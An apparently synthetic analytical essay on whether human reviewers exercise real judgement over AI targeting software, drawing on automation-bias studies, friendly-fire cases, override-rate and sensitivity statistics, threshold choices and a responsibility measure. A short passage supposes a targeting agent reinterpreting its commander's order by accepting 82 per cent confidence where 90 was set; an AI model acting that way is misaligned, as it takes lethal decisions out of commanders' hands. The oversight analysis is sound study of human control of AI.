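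The experiment also differs from a targeting cell in two ways that probably make people look less deferential than they would be at work. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer usually opens a file that already has the software's label at the top. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who use a system that is right 98% of the time may therefore be less prepared for its errors.

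The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' better results. Cadets did know more about AI, but in the model, being at West Point predicted who would follow wrong advice, while knowledge of AI and trust in it did not. The cadets' advantage might come from training in high-stakes decisions, from the kind of person who attends a military academy, or from being better at the task, since a person who can't tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft and the public 52 per cent, when guessing would give about 50. The model found no separate effect of practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill.

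### The earlier study of 9,000 people

The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024). Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to find out whether familiarity with AI made people rely on it more or less. They combined answers about knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index of AI background.

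People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners who have learned a little overestimate what they know. The 16 per cent figure is based on fewer people, because most respondents scored in the bottom third of the background scale.

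If the curve holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI could make reviewers more deferential than no course at all. But the curve counts all switches, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so less reliance on the machine could mean that people resisted its errors or that they ignored its help. In an appendix, Horowitz and Kahn examined the direction of switches among respondents who had done badly during practice. Among those with little AI background, only about half of the switches after an algorithm's advice went in the right direction, compared with close to 70 per cent among those with the most background. This result is more useful than the curve for designing a review, because it concerns whether people follow the right advice.

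### Experts at their own work

An analyst with ten years' experience of interpreting drone video might resist a wrong label better than a cadet looking at an unfamiliar tail fin. Research on other professions gives this some support, but the findings are inconsistent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews studies of people who analyse data with AI assistance. Some found that users trusted the AI over their own judgement, while others found little or no sign of this. Studies of experts in their own field also disagreed, even when the software worked in a similar way, by suggesting one answer that the expert could accept or reject.

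Ziadeh and Knoche blame much of the confusion on studies that describe their tasks poorly or test people who would never do the task in real life. They also report that experts depend less on the software's explanation of a particular case because they can often decide from the raw data, as a doctor can choose a treatment from a patient's records. This is a good reason to expect weaker bias among experts who have the raw data and can read it, but it doesn't guarantee it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

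Targeting staff may also find it harder than doctors to become experts in this sense. A dermatologist sends a sample to a laboratory and learns whether the mole was cancerous, but a reviewer who approves a strike often learns only that the bomb hit the building. A reviewer who doesn't know which approvals were mistakes could become faster and more confident over ten years without getting better at spotting a false file.

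*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports inconsistent benefits from training overseers and from showing them the system's confidence scores. An armed force that adopts either measure should test whether it helps its own reviewers.

### Patriot in 2003 and the Vincennes in 1988

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory calculated that these two incidents made up 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the combat phase of the war.

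*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Patriot was only in a semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents. The system misidentified the aircraft, and a human operator confirmed the engagement. This was an error of commission by someone in the loop, and the paper traces it to choices the Army had made long before. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because crews have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Critics said that training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it.

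Training was another cause, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied. They brought habits suited to missiles into airspace full of allied planes. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for 35 years, concluded that a crew without adequate training turns an automated system into a fully automated one (Breaking Defense, 2017).

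The US Navy staffs and trains its Aegis crews to favour human decisions. Several sailors help identify each radar contact, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people.

Kahn and her co-authors write in both papers that the crew disregarded a correct identification from Aegis. The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), gives a different account. In an endorsement attached to the report, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that Aegis had never been advertised as able to identify a type of aircraft, which was left to human judgement. The crew therefore had accurate sensor data, which they misread, but no correct identification from Aegis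 to reject.

Shortly after the airliner took off, a crew member picked up what looked like a military identification signal and announced that the plane was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The signal may have come from another aircraft, because he had left his equipment pointed at the airfield instead of following the airliner. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room questioned the F-14 label. The airliner was climbing, but in the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, a sailor reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was above 13,000 feet when the ship fired.

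The Vincennes is therefore only a loose example of algorithm aversion, but its crew did make the opposite mistake from the Patriot operators, who accepted a machine's false identification in 2003. The Vincennes crew had accurate readings from a machine in 1988 and acted on what they expected to see. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, after warnings of an attack that weekend, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. The chairman doubted that the altitude mistake alone decided the outcome. As in the Patriot case, almost everyone accepted an identification from a source they trusted, but the F-14 label came from a shipmate.

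These cases suggest that making operators more sceptical of the computer is not always an improvement. If an army responded to the Patriot losses by praising every operator who overruled the computer, its crews might learn to dismiss accurate warnings about an airliner.

### When agreement is the safe choice

The Patriot crews learned to defer partly from their own organisation. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) cites psychological research showing that motivation, organisation and context contribute to automation bias, and that whoever uses a system controls these factors, rather than whoever built it. Some deference may not be a thinking error, because a reviewer can suspect that a file is wrong and still find it safer to agree.

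The officer reviewing the warehouse strike risks more personal blame for rejecting it than for approving it. If the officer approves it and the sacks contained flour, the mistake may never be discovered, and if it is, the software, the analysts, the legal adviser and the commander will share the blame with the officer. If the officer rejects it and the sacks hid ammunition, the shells may reach the front, and the log will show only the officer's name beside the rejection.

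Some invented numbers show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose a bad approval has a 1 in 10 chance of coming to light and would then do 10 units of damage to the officer's career. A bad rejection has a 1 in 2 chance of coming to light and would then do 5 units. The expected damage is 1 unit for a bad approval and 2.5 units for a bad rejection. If the officer thinks there is a probability *p* that the file is wrong, the expected damage is *p* × 1 from approving it and (1 − *p*) × 2.5 from rejecting it. These are equal when *p* is about 0.71, so an officer who cared only about career damage would approve every file unless at least 71 per cent sure that it was wrong. Teaching that officer to doubt the software would do little good, because the officer already doubts it and approves anyway.

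People tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, as Kahn and colleagues note, and this should favour declining to bomb something. But the design of the process can reverse this effect. If files go forward unless somebody objects, and an objection needs a written reason, a person has to defend rejecting a file rather than approving it.

Routine can also make approval meaningless. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often stopped with unexplained error messages and prompted its operator to "press P to proceed". Operators did so dozens or even hundreds of times a day. When the machine really was malfunctioning, they pressed P again, and one operator unknowingly gave a patient repeated overdoses.

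Organisations can go further and punish people who contradict a system. The British Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because a faulty accounting program showed money missing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat this as automation bias by an institution, which chose to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves despite substantial evidence of a fault in the program.

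An auditor can look for these incentives directly, starting by comparing the work each choice takes. Approving may take one click, while rejecting takes a paragraph and a call to a superior. The auditor can also check personnel records for what happened to the reviewers who rejected the most files, and for whether anyone has received credit for a rejection that proved correct. The standing orders should be read too. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures call for staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, not a biased operator.

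### Two cells with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of software recommendations that reviewers reject or change, is very weak evidence of whether anyone is exercising judgement. It is the obvious measure of deference, and it is easy to collect because the software records it automatically.

Suppose two cells each review 1,000 nominations and reject 20. In the first cell, the software made 20 mistakes and the reviewers caught all of them. In the second, the software made 100 mistakes, and the reviewers rejected nominations at random because they felt they ought to reject some.

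| | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|
| Nominations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong nominations | 20 | 100 |
| Rejections | 20 | 20 |
| Override rate | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 20 | About 2 |
| Correct nominations rejected | 0 | About 18 |
| Wrong nominations approved | 0 | About 98 |

Random rejection removes 2 per cent of all files, so on average it catches about 2 of the 100 wrong ones. About one time in eight, it would catch none. Either cell could still truthfully report that its officers had overruled the software 20 times.

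A higher override rate would not prove that reviewers were using their own judgement either. If the second cell rejected 500 files at random, it would stop about 50 wrong attacks, but only by halving the total number of attacks, and the reviewers would still not know which files were wrong. The rate can also fall because engineers have fixed a fault, leaving careful reviewers with less to reject.

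An override rate of exactly zero over thousands of files is stronger evidence of deference, because no targeting software is likely to be that accurate. Even then, the auditor needs a log that records whether reviewers informally sent files back before making a formal decision. The auditor also has to separate overrides based on a judgement of the target from those made for other reasons, such as changing the hour of a strike because no aircraft is free.

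### Telling right advice from wrong

The two cells differ in how well the reviewers can tell right advice from wrong. Psychologists call this ability sensitivity and measure it with signal detection theory. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

The calculation starts with the hit rate, *H*, which is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject, and the false-alarm rate, *F*, which is the share of correct recommendations that they reject. In the first cell, *H* is 100 per cent and *F* is zero. In the second, both are 2 per cent, so reviewers are no more likely to reject a wrong recommendation than a correct one.

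Sensitivity, written *d′*, measures the distance between the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Random rejection gives a *d′* of 0, whatever share of files the reviewers reject. A second quantity, the criterion *c*, describes how much evidence of a problem reviewers need before they reject:

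*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

A low or negative *c* indicates a suspicious reviewer, and a high *c* a lenient one. Rates of exactly 0 or 100 per cent would make *z* infinite, so analysts adjust them slightly first. With the usual adjustment, the first cell's *d′* is about 5.3, far higher than real reviewers could expect to achieve.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why rejections of bad recommendations should be counted separately from rejections of good ones. Five language models checked an assistant's restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. On average, the models caught at least 99 per cent of the bad recommendations. When the researchers attached a longer account of how the assistant had supposedly verified its choice, the models also rejected more of the good ones. One model went from rejecting 58 per cent of the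 good recommendations to rejecting 96 per cent. Anyone counting only total rejections would have thought it was checking more carefully. These overseers were machines, and the two most advanced barely changed, so the size of the effect may not carry over to officers, but a rise in officers' rejections would not by itself show more careful checking either.

The two numbers can also help an auditor find out why reviewers are letting mistakes through. Suppose that, before the software arrived, reviewers rejected 70 per cent of bad files from human analysts and 10 per cent of good ones. Two headquarters then adopt the software:

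| | Bad files rejected | Good files rejected | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Criterion (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 70 per cent | 10 per cent | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Headquarters A, with software | 35 per cent | 5 per cent | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Headquarters B, with software | 50 per cent | 3.5 per cent | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Reviewers at both headquarters now let more bad files through. In A, they have become worse at telling good files from bad ones, which shows up as a lower *d′*, perhaps because they no longer open the video or have forgotten how to read it. The auditor should check whether the software's mistakes are harder to spot than the analysts' were, because that would also lower *d′*. In B, reviewers can tell good files from bad ones as well as before, but they want much stronger evidence before they reject anything. Pressure to agree is a likely cause, and more training in image analysis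 would not fix this.

This gives the error-correction criterion for displacement. Reviewers' judgement is central only if they are much less likely to approve a wrong recommendation than a correct one. It has moved towards the periphery if that difference is smaller than it was when people did the same work without the software. The second cell does not meet the first condition at all. Judgement has moved towards the periphery in both headquarters A and B, since a bad file's chance of approval was 30 per cent before the software and is now 65 per cent in A and 50 per cent in B.

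Applying the criterion requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and staff often never find this out during a war. One way to address this is for an auditor to mix seeded test cases, which are files with a known flaw, in with real ones. The audit needs enough flawed files to estimate the reviewers' hit rate precisely. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, the best estimate is 60 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent.

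Reviewers' own assessments of how well they are doing are unreliable. *Looks Fine to Me*, a 2026 study, had 36 people supervise an AI agent on programming tasks, some of which contained hidden defects. Participants who missed a defect were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have revealed it, or found evidence of it and misinterpreted it. An officer in a targeting cell would make the first mistake by confirming that every field in a file has an entry without checking whether the entries are correct.

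Auditors should also ask for the reason behind each rejection. In a study by Chen and colleagues, the models correctly named the requirement that a bad recommendation had broken in 98 per cent of the cases they caught. An officer who rejects the warehouse file because the photograph is blurred has stopped the attack, but might approve it tomorrow if the photograph is sharper, even though the warehouse still holds flour.

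## When judgement moves to designers and commanders

A headquarters whose reviewers miss half of the bad files can retrain the reviewers or produce fewer bad files. Producing fewer depends on decisions people make long before a file exists. Some officers and scholars think human judgement belongs mainly in those decisions. In their view, software has moved judgement to an earlier stage rather than removing it.

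*Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, a paper by Boardman and McNeish from the British government's defence laboratory, lists many such decisions. Before a system enters service, people write its requirements, choose its training data, design its displays and test it. Commanders then limit where, when and how it may act, and define when it must abort. They can also set a limit on civilian harm, for example by requiring a subordinate to ask permission before any strike likely to kill more than five civilians. Designers can also build in protection for people and objects that forces may not attack. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) describes Athena AI, an Australian tool that identifies them. Ethicists and legal researchers helped to design it, so their judgement affects what every later user sees.

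In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a study for the US Army War College, Deveraux (2026) argues that humans always control autonomous weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. He wants the Pentagon to certify operators, specify which commanders may release which weapons, restrict how the weapons are used and investigate mistakes. Staff planning a mission would work through a checklist of flight paths, engagement areas, target types and the time a weapon may operate without human contact. Deveraux thinks trained staff who have planned a lawful attack this way have already exercised the judgement needed to launch.

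His precedents include mines. Whoever lays a minefield decides what it is for and where it goes, and nobody approves each explosion. But a mine laid to stop a tank column can destroy a farmer's tractor twenty years later, because the person who made the judgement can no longer change it.

### The case against a late override

Management professor Michael Santoro argues against relying on last-minute correction in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He thinks having a human approve each decision works worst in combat, because time is short, information is poor and nobody can reverse the result. This contradicts the usual assumption that human approval becomes more important as the stakes rise.

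In his example, soldiers have intelligence linking a threat to a white van and little other information. They then see one, which may contain explosives or nothing dangerous. The usual view is that a person on the spot can judge from the van's route, its timing and how its driver behaves. Santoro replies that if these cues are regular enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and frightened. He argues similarly that if a model trained on extensive data can't handle an unfamiliar situation, an operator with seconds to decide probably can't either.

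Somebody also has to decide how many harmless vans it is acceptable to attack to stop one bomb. Soldiers would disagree about the number, and the same soldier might choose a different one on another day. Santoro wants political and military leaders to settle this in advance through doctrine and rules of engagement. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong, such as a drift in the kind of target it engages, rather than second-guess each decision.

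The argument is convincing when the operator has only the system's information, a condition Santoro himself states. It is much weaker when the operator has another source. A patrol that watched the driver unload bread an hour ago has information the model lacks, and the patrol's late objection could be the best evidence available. Santoro also gives no measurements comparing late correction with better design. The Patriot losses of 2003 support him in part, since operators confirmed false identifications. But the Army's earlier decision to make automatic engagement the default contributed to those losses, so early decisions can be badly wrong too.

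### Command in place of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing meaningful human control with a standard based on how armies already treat subordinates. Under "mission command", a commander explains what to achieve and why, sets limits, and lets subordinates work out how. The paper would have commanders treat machines the same way. It argues that constant supervision slows a machine down and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam.

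Boardman and McNeish agree that control in advance may be the only option when communications fail, threats arrive too fast or there are too many machines to supervise. But they require people to have allowed for the moral and legal contingencies beforehand, which is a demanding condition.

Hepworth's team illustrate their proposal with a fictional rescue. A soldier is badly wounded, aircraft can't reach him, and the commander sends him to hospital in an uncrewed vehicle. The commander picks one of three routes, puts concealment ahead of speed, and instructs the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, within its limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but it doesn't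 get through, so the vehicle takes the detour. The commander learns of this partway through and approves it.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, which seems sensible for an ambulance, since a good human driver would have done the same. But suppose the vehicle had been an armed drone with a limit of five expected civilian deaths, and it had attacked with seven expected because the target was important. Approval afterwards would not help the two additional people, and the commander would not have decided whether the attack went ahead.

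American policy, as Deveraux describes it, is stricter for autonomous weapons. A weapon that can't complete its mission within its limits must get new guidance from an operator, and if it can't get any, it must return to base or destroy itself. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) supports such caution by arguing that a drone that normally checks a target against an operator and other intelligence may lack sufficient justification to attack when it has only its own camera. A lethal machine must be allowed to do less after losing its link if people's earlier judgement is to keep governing its actions.

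### DiNapoli's case for dropping the loop

In *The End of the Loop*, Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop asking whether a human is in or on the loop. He finds four faults in the idea. First, people can draw the loop wherever they like. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on it if the process is keeping a safe distance. Second, the label sets no minimum standard, since a person asleep at the switch still counts. Third, it obscures the role of the people who designed and tested the system. Fourth, it describes humans by their position relative to a machine, when the machine should be subordinate to them.

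He would ask instead whether a human can "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, operators, or supervisors of the whole system. Less involvement in one role requires more in another. He compares this to a father walking with two four-year-olds. The father has spent years teaching his own child, so she will stop at the road when told, but he may have to grab the neighbour's child by the hand.

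DiNapoli's military example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. An operator may have only moments to authorise it to fire, and it can also fire without an operator. He quotes the view that software engineers make the real decision, because they studied the data and wrote the program that recognises a threat. He argues that people can also come to understand software by testing it, even if nobody can follow its inner workings, just as Kepler understood how planets move decades before Newton explained why.

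His standard is better for detecting displacement than checking for a human in the loop, because a person can be present and still fail it. But he doesn't say how much testing would make up for a given lack of supervision, so two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts. The ICRC, which he cites, doubts that control during development and deployment can make up for having little or none when a weapon selects and attacks a target.

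Deveraux goes further and would redefine the loop to cover everything people do in designing and using a weapon. By his own account, no weapon could then count as outside human control. This definition would therefore be useless to an auditor.

### One threshold, three thousand names

Suppose software scores each man in a city on how likely he is to be a fighter, and puts everyone above a threshold on a target list. At a threshold of 90 per cent, the list has 2,000 names. Someone then lowers the threshold to 80 per cent, which adds 3,000 names. These numbers are invented. The confidence levels Israel accepted for its Lavender system are in dispute.

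Assume for now that the scores are accurate, so that 85 per cent of the people who score 85 really are fighters. If the original names average 95 and the new ones average 85, the change looks like this:

| | Threshold at 90 | Added by the change | Threshold at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Fighters | 1,900 | 2,550 | 4,450 |
| Not fighters | 100 | 450 | 550 |
| Share who are not fighters | 5 per cent | 15 per cent | 11 per cent |

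A briefing officer could truthfully say either that the list's accuracy has fallen from 95 to 89 per cent or that it now has more than five times as many people on it by mistake. The middle column is the most useful to whoever makes the decision, because the choice is whether to add 2,550 fighters along with 450 people who are not fighters.

Early judgement can have a much larger effect than later review. The ten reviewers who manage 133 proper reviews a day would need more than three weeks to check the additional names. If they rejected 35 per cent of bad files, like the reviewers in headquarters A, they would remove about 158 of the 450 and leave 292. Restoring the old threshold would immediately remove all 450, along with the 2,550 fighters. A mistake about the threshold also affects thousands of files, rather than the single file affected by a reviewer's mistake.

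The scores may also be inaccurate. Suppose the software treats frequent changes of address as suspicious, and engineers tested it before bombing forced half the city to move. Perhaps only 60 per cent of the people scoring between 80 and 90 are now fighters. The change would then add 1,200 people by mistake instead of 450, and the screen would still show a setting of 80.

### Who made the choice

In this invented case, an engineer set the threshold at 90 after testing. In the fifth week of the war, the colonel in charge of the targeting staff lowered it because the staff were running out of targets. The colonel had seen a slide with a projection that the list would grow to 5,000 names and stay 89 per cent accurate. The slide left out the 450 people and the age of the test data. The commander had agreed to "expand the target list" but never saw a percentage, and the legal adviser didn't know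 the threshold existed.

The colonel therefore made the choice, relying on an average that didn't show the choice's main drawback. The commander's agreement was too vague to count as a judgement about how much doubt to accept. The engineer understood the software best but didn't know about the change.

An auditor can reconstruct this only if the headquarters kept the right records. The software's log may show the account, the time and the new value, but probably not the reason or the error figures the colonel had. Each target file should also contain the person's score and the threshold in force that day. If the van driver scored 84, he was on the list only because of the colonel's change. If 220 of the 400 people attacked scored between 80 and 90, the same change made 55 per cent of the strikes possible.

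DiNapoli considers who should answer for different errors, using the example of a commander who orders a drone to strike a man in a blue hat, and the drone kills a civilian. If the description was too broad or wrong, responsibility lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with the designers and testers. If the drone could never tell the colours apart and the commander didn't know, the people who trained its operators may be responsible. DiNapoli notes in a footnote that responsibility may be hard to establish in practice, and that any inquiry has to start with traceable records.

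Santoro would also distinguish degrees of fault, as military law already does. An engineer who followed the rules in good faith is less at fault than one who ignored a known failure. If the engineer knew that the software gave displaced people higher scores and left this out of the manual, much of the blame would move from the colonel to the engineer.

Institutions don't always trace responsibility back that far. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. According to a news investigation that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or introducing the technology faced any known consequences. An armed force that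 says judgement now lies with its designers should be able to name them and show that they answer for their decisions.

### What an early decision can miss

The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each attack, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) cites the treaty definition of an attack as an act of violence against an adversary. Under that definition, each strike is an attack that the law requires someone to assess. The colonel's decision to change a threshold is not an attack, because it is not an act of violence.

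A percentage doesn't fit the legal rules well either, because the law sets no fixed numerical threshold for proof, as *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) points out. An 84 per cent score might be enough when there is no way to learn more, but not when a drone could watch the house for another day. A preset limit on civilian deaths has a similar weakness. Five deaths might be proportionate if the target is a general planning an offensive, but plainly excessive if he drives a supply van.

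Supporters of early judgement have a good reply for some targets. A 2018 American working paper, which Deveraux quotes, describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex. If the whole area is a military objective, choosing the area satisfies the rule of distinction for everything the weapon might hit, much as it does for artillery. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, says it is enough if using the weapon is "tied directly to a deliberate human decision" to carry out a lawful attack. The headquarters strike meets that standard, but the colonel's threshold doesn't, because the colonel had decided how much doubt to accept without deciding to attack anyone in particular.

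Circumstances can also change after the decision. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* gives the example of a vehicle driving through a town, where the likely harm changes as the vehicle passes people and buildings. Designers can program software to keep recalculating the harm, but only for changes they anticipated. Boardman and McNeish want forces to reassess human control after engineers retrain a model or commanders use it somewhere new, but admit that doing this quickly during an operation will be hard.

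Rules may not cover everything that matters. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that rules generally have exceptions, and that a system may correctly identify a lawful target but miss a moral reason not to attack. DiNapoli imagines an autonomous Reaper drone following fighters through a crowded street. The drone waits until they turn into a quieter street, then fires, killing them and several civilians. Had it waited one more block, the fighters would have been alone. DiNapoli considers the strike lawful but thinks a human might have waited. But the strike may have been unlawful, because the duty to take feasible precautions could have required waiting.

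A designer could add a rule about waiting for open ground. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges the broader claim that machines can never obey the law because they lack human understanding and compassion. If he is right, the problem with the Reaper is what its designers left out. But they had to anticipate that street, whereas a person watching the video only had to notice the clearing.

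Systems that reinterpret their instructions cause a different problem, because the early decision may no longer apply by the time of the strike. The colonel's threshold is at least the same in every file. An agent of the kind Davidovic describes might accept 82 per cent when its commander had ordered 90, and the commander's threshold would then explain little about the strike.

### How far earlier judgement reaches

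Earlier judgement is still central to a strike if it meets four conditions:

1. It addressed the kind of case that arose.
2. The person who made it had the authority to do so and knew the error rates.
3. People could revise it as conditions changed, and did.
4. It left the machine little to interpret.

An auditor can check the first condition by describing the actual case to the person who made the decision and checking the records for signs that they had considered a similar one. For the second, the auditor needs the order that gave that person authority, and can ask them to state the error rates for the cases their decision added. For the third, the auditor needs the date of the last revision and the time between a major change, such as half a city's population fleeing, and the next review. To test the fourth, the commander could mark 30 sample cases as inside or outside the instruction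 without seeing the machine's answers. If the machine's answers differ on eight of them, the machine is determining much of what the instruction means.

| | Munition hunting radars in an empty desert | Threshold lowered to 80 | Agent told to find a supply network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressed this kind of case | Yes, the only radars there were military | No, nobody considered displaced people | No, the commander had no particular kind of person in mind |
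| Authority and error rates | Yes, if the officer had seen test results | Authority unclear, error rates out of date | Error rates probably unknown for a new task |
| Revised as conditions changed | Little need within one hour | Possible in seconds, but nobody did it | Possible, but the agent may revise its own plan first |
| Little left to interpret | Yes | Yes for the cut-off, no for the score | No |
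| Earlier judgement central | Yes | No | No |

The colonel could have done much better by having the staff check a fresh sample of names scoring between 80 and 90, stop counting changes of address, and make the threshold return to 90 after a week unless the commander renewed it. The colonel's judgement would then have been central to how much doubt the force accepted. But the colonel had never heard of the van driver, so that judgement still wouldn't have settled whether the driver was a fighter. Unless a reviewer formed a view about that, the driver's classification depended on the score alone.

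## Calculating how much the human changes the outcome

If the van driver's classification depended only on the score, replacing the reviewing officer would not have changed it. An auditor can calculate how far this is true of a whole targeting cell, using the method in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018). The method measures how uncertain an observer who knows everything the machine reported would still be about the human's decision, with zero uncertainty meaning that the human added nothing.

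Douer and Meyer call the result "responsibility", meaning a person's causal contribution, not duty or blame. A less loaded name is "the human share of the outcome". It is the part of the variation in final decisions that the machine's output does not account for.

### Uncertainty in bits

Entropy measures uncertainty, usually in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If a cell approves half of all candidates for attack, someone who knows nothing else about a candidate is as uncertain about the decision as about the coin. If the cell approves 99 per cent, "approved" is a safe guess, and the entropy is only 0.08 bits. For a yes-or-no decision with a probability *p* of approval, the formula is:

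*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

Here *H* stands for entropy, not for the hit rate used to calculate sensitivity.

Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the machine's output. To find it, the auditor calculates the entropy separately for the candidates that the machine recommended and those it did not, then averages the two according to the size of each group. The human share is this remaining uncertainty divided by the total:

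human share = *H*(*X*|*Y*) ÷ *H*(*X*)

*X* is the human's decision and *Y* is the machine's output. Douer and Meyer write a slash where most textbooks use a vertical bar. The numerator also equals *H*(*X*,*Y*) − *H*(*Y*), the uncertainty about both together minus the uncertainty about the machine's output. Two of their later papers misprint the last term as *H*(*X*), which would give the uncertainty left about the machine's output once the human's decision is known.

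### A thousand candidates

Suppose the machine recommends striking 500 of 1,000 candidates. Reviewers reject 100 of those 500 and approve 100 of the other 500, so they also approve 500 in total. Because they approve half of all candidates, the total uncertainty about their decisions is 1 bit. Within each group the decisions split 80 to 20, so 0.72 bits remain once the machine's recommendation is known, and the human share is 72 per cent.

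| Departures in each group | Decisions that differ from the advice | Uncertainty left | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 200 of 1,000 | 0.72 bits | 72 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 50 of 1,000 | 0.29 bits | 29 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 of 1,000 | 0.08 bits | 8 per cent |

These shares differ from the proportion of decisions that the humans changed. In the last row, the humans changed 1 per cent of the decisions but their share is 8 per cent, because rare departures are hard to predict and entropy gives them extra weight. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing two cells, or two months in the same cell, than on its own.

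The auditor also has to include the candidates the machine did not recommend. Suppose reviewers see only the 500 recommended files and reject 10 of them. The machine's advice is the same for all 500, so it can't explain any of the variation in the reviewers' decisions, and the formula gives a human share of 100 per cent. If the auditor adds the 500 candidates who never reached a reviewer, the share falls to 7 per cent. The second figure is the right one for this cell, because software almost entirely determined who was attacked.

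In Douer and Meyer's full version, *Y* covers everything the machine measured and inferred as well as its final recommendation. This matters when software also assembles the file. If the log contains only recommendations, an officer who rejects every file with a blurred photograph appears to contribute a lot, even though the software picked the photographs. The formula also counts earlier human choices, such as the colonel's threshold, as part of the machine, so it measures only the share of the people who review the output.

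### Why the last word can count for little

Douer and Meyer applied their model to a weapon that detects objects and classifies each as a target or not, after which a human engages or aborts. The human can overrule either classification, so the human's choice fully determines what the weapon does. But that choice depends partly on the classification, and the more it does, the smaller the human's share in determining the outcome.

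The calculation treated the human and the machine as two detectors looking at different evidence, each with its own sensitivity (*d′*). It assumed that the human knew the machine's error rates and made the best possible use of both sources. In the main example, one object in five was a real target. The human share fell below 20 per cent when the machine was more than twice as sensitive as the human, and was close to zero when the machine was more than three times as sensitive. When the two were equally good, the share was 40 to 60 per cent. When they were equally poor, it was 60 to 80 per cent, because a poor machine adds little to what the human can see.

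The human's share is low in this model because following a much better detector is rational, not because the human is lazy, rushed or afraid of a superior. Douer and Meyer therefore think that demands to keep a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". They also found no difference between a human in the loop and one on the loop, but that result depends on leaving out time and effort. With four seconds to act, it matters a great deal whether the weapon fires or holds by default.

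The share rises if the human and the machine give different weights to each kind of mistake. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the share was below 10 per cent when both had about the same threshold of evidence for calling something a target. It rose to between 40 and 50 per cent when their thresholds differed more than tenfold. An officer who cares a great deal about sparing civilians should therefore often depart from software tuned to miss as few fighters as possible, even if the software is better at telling fighters from civilians.

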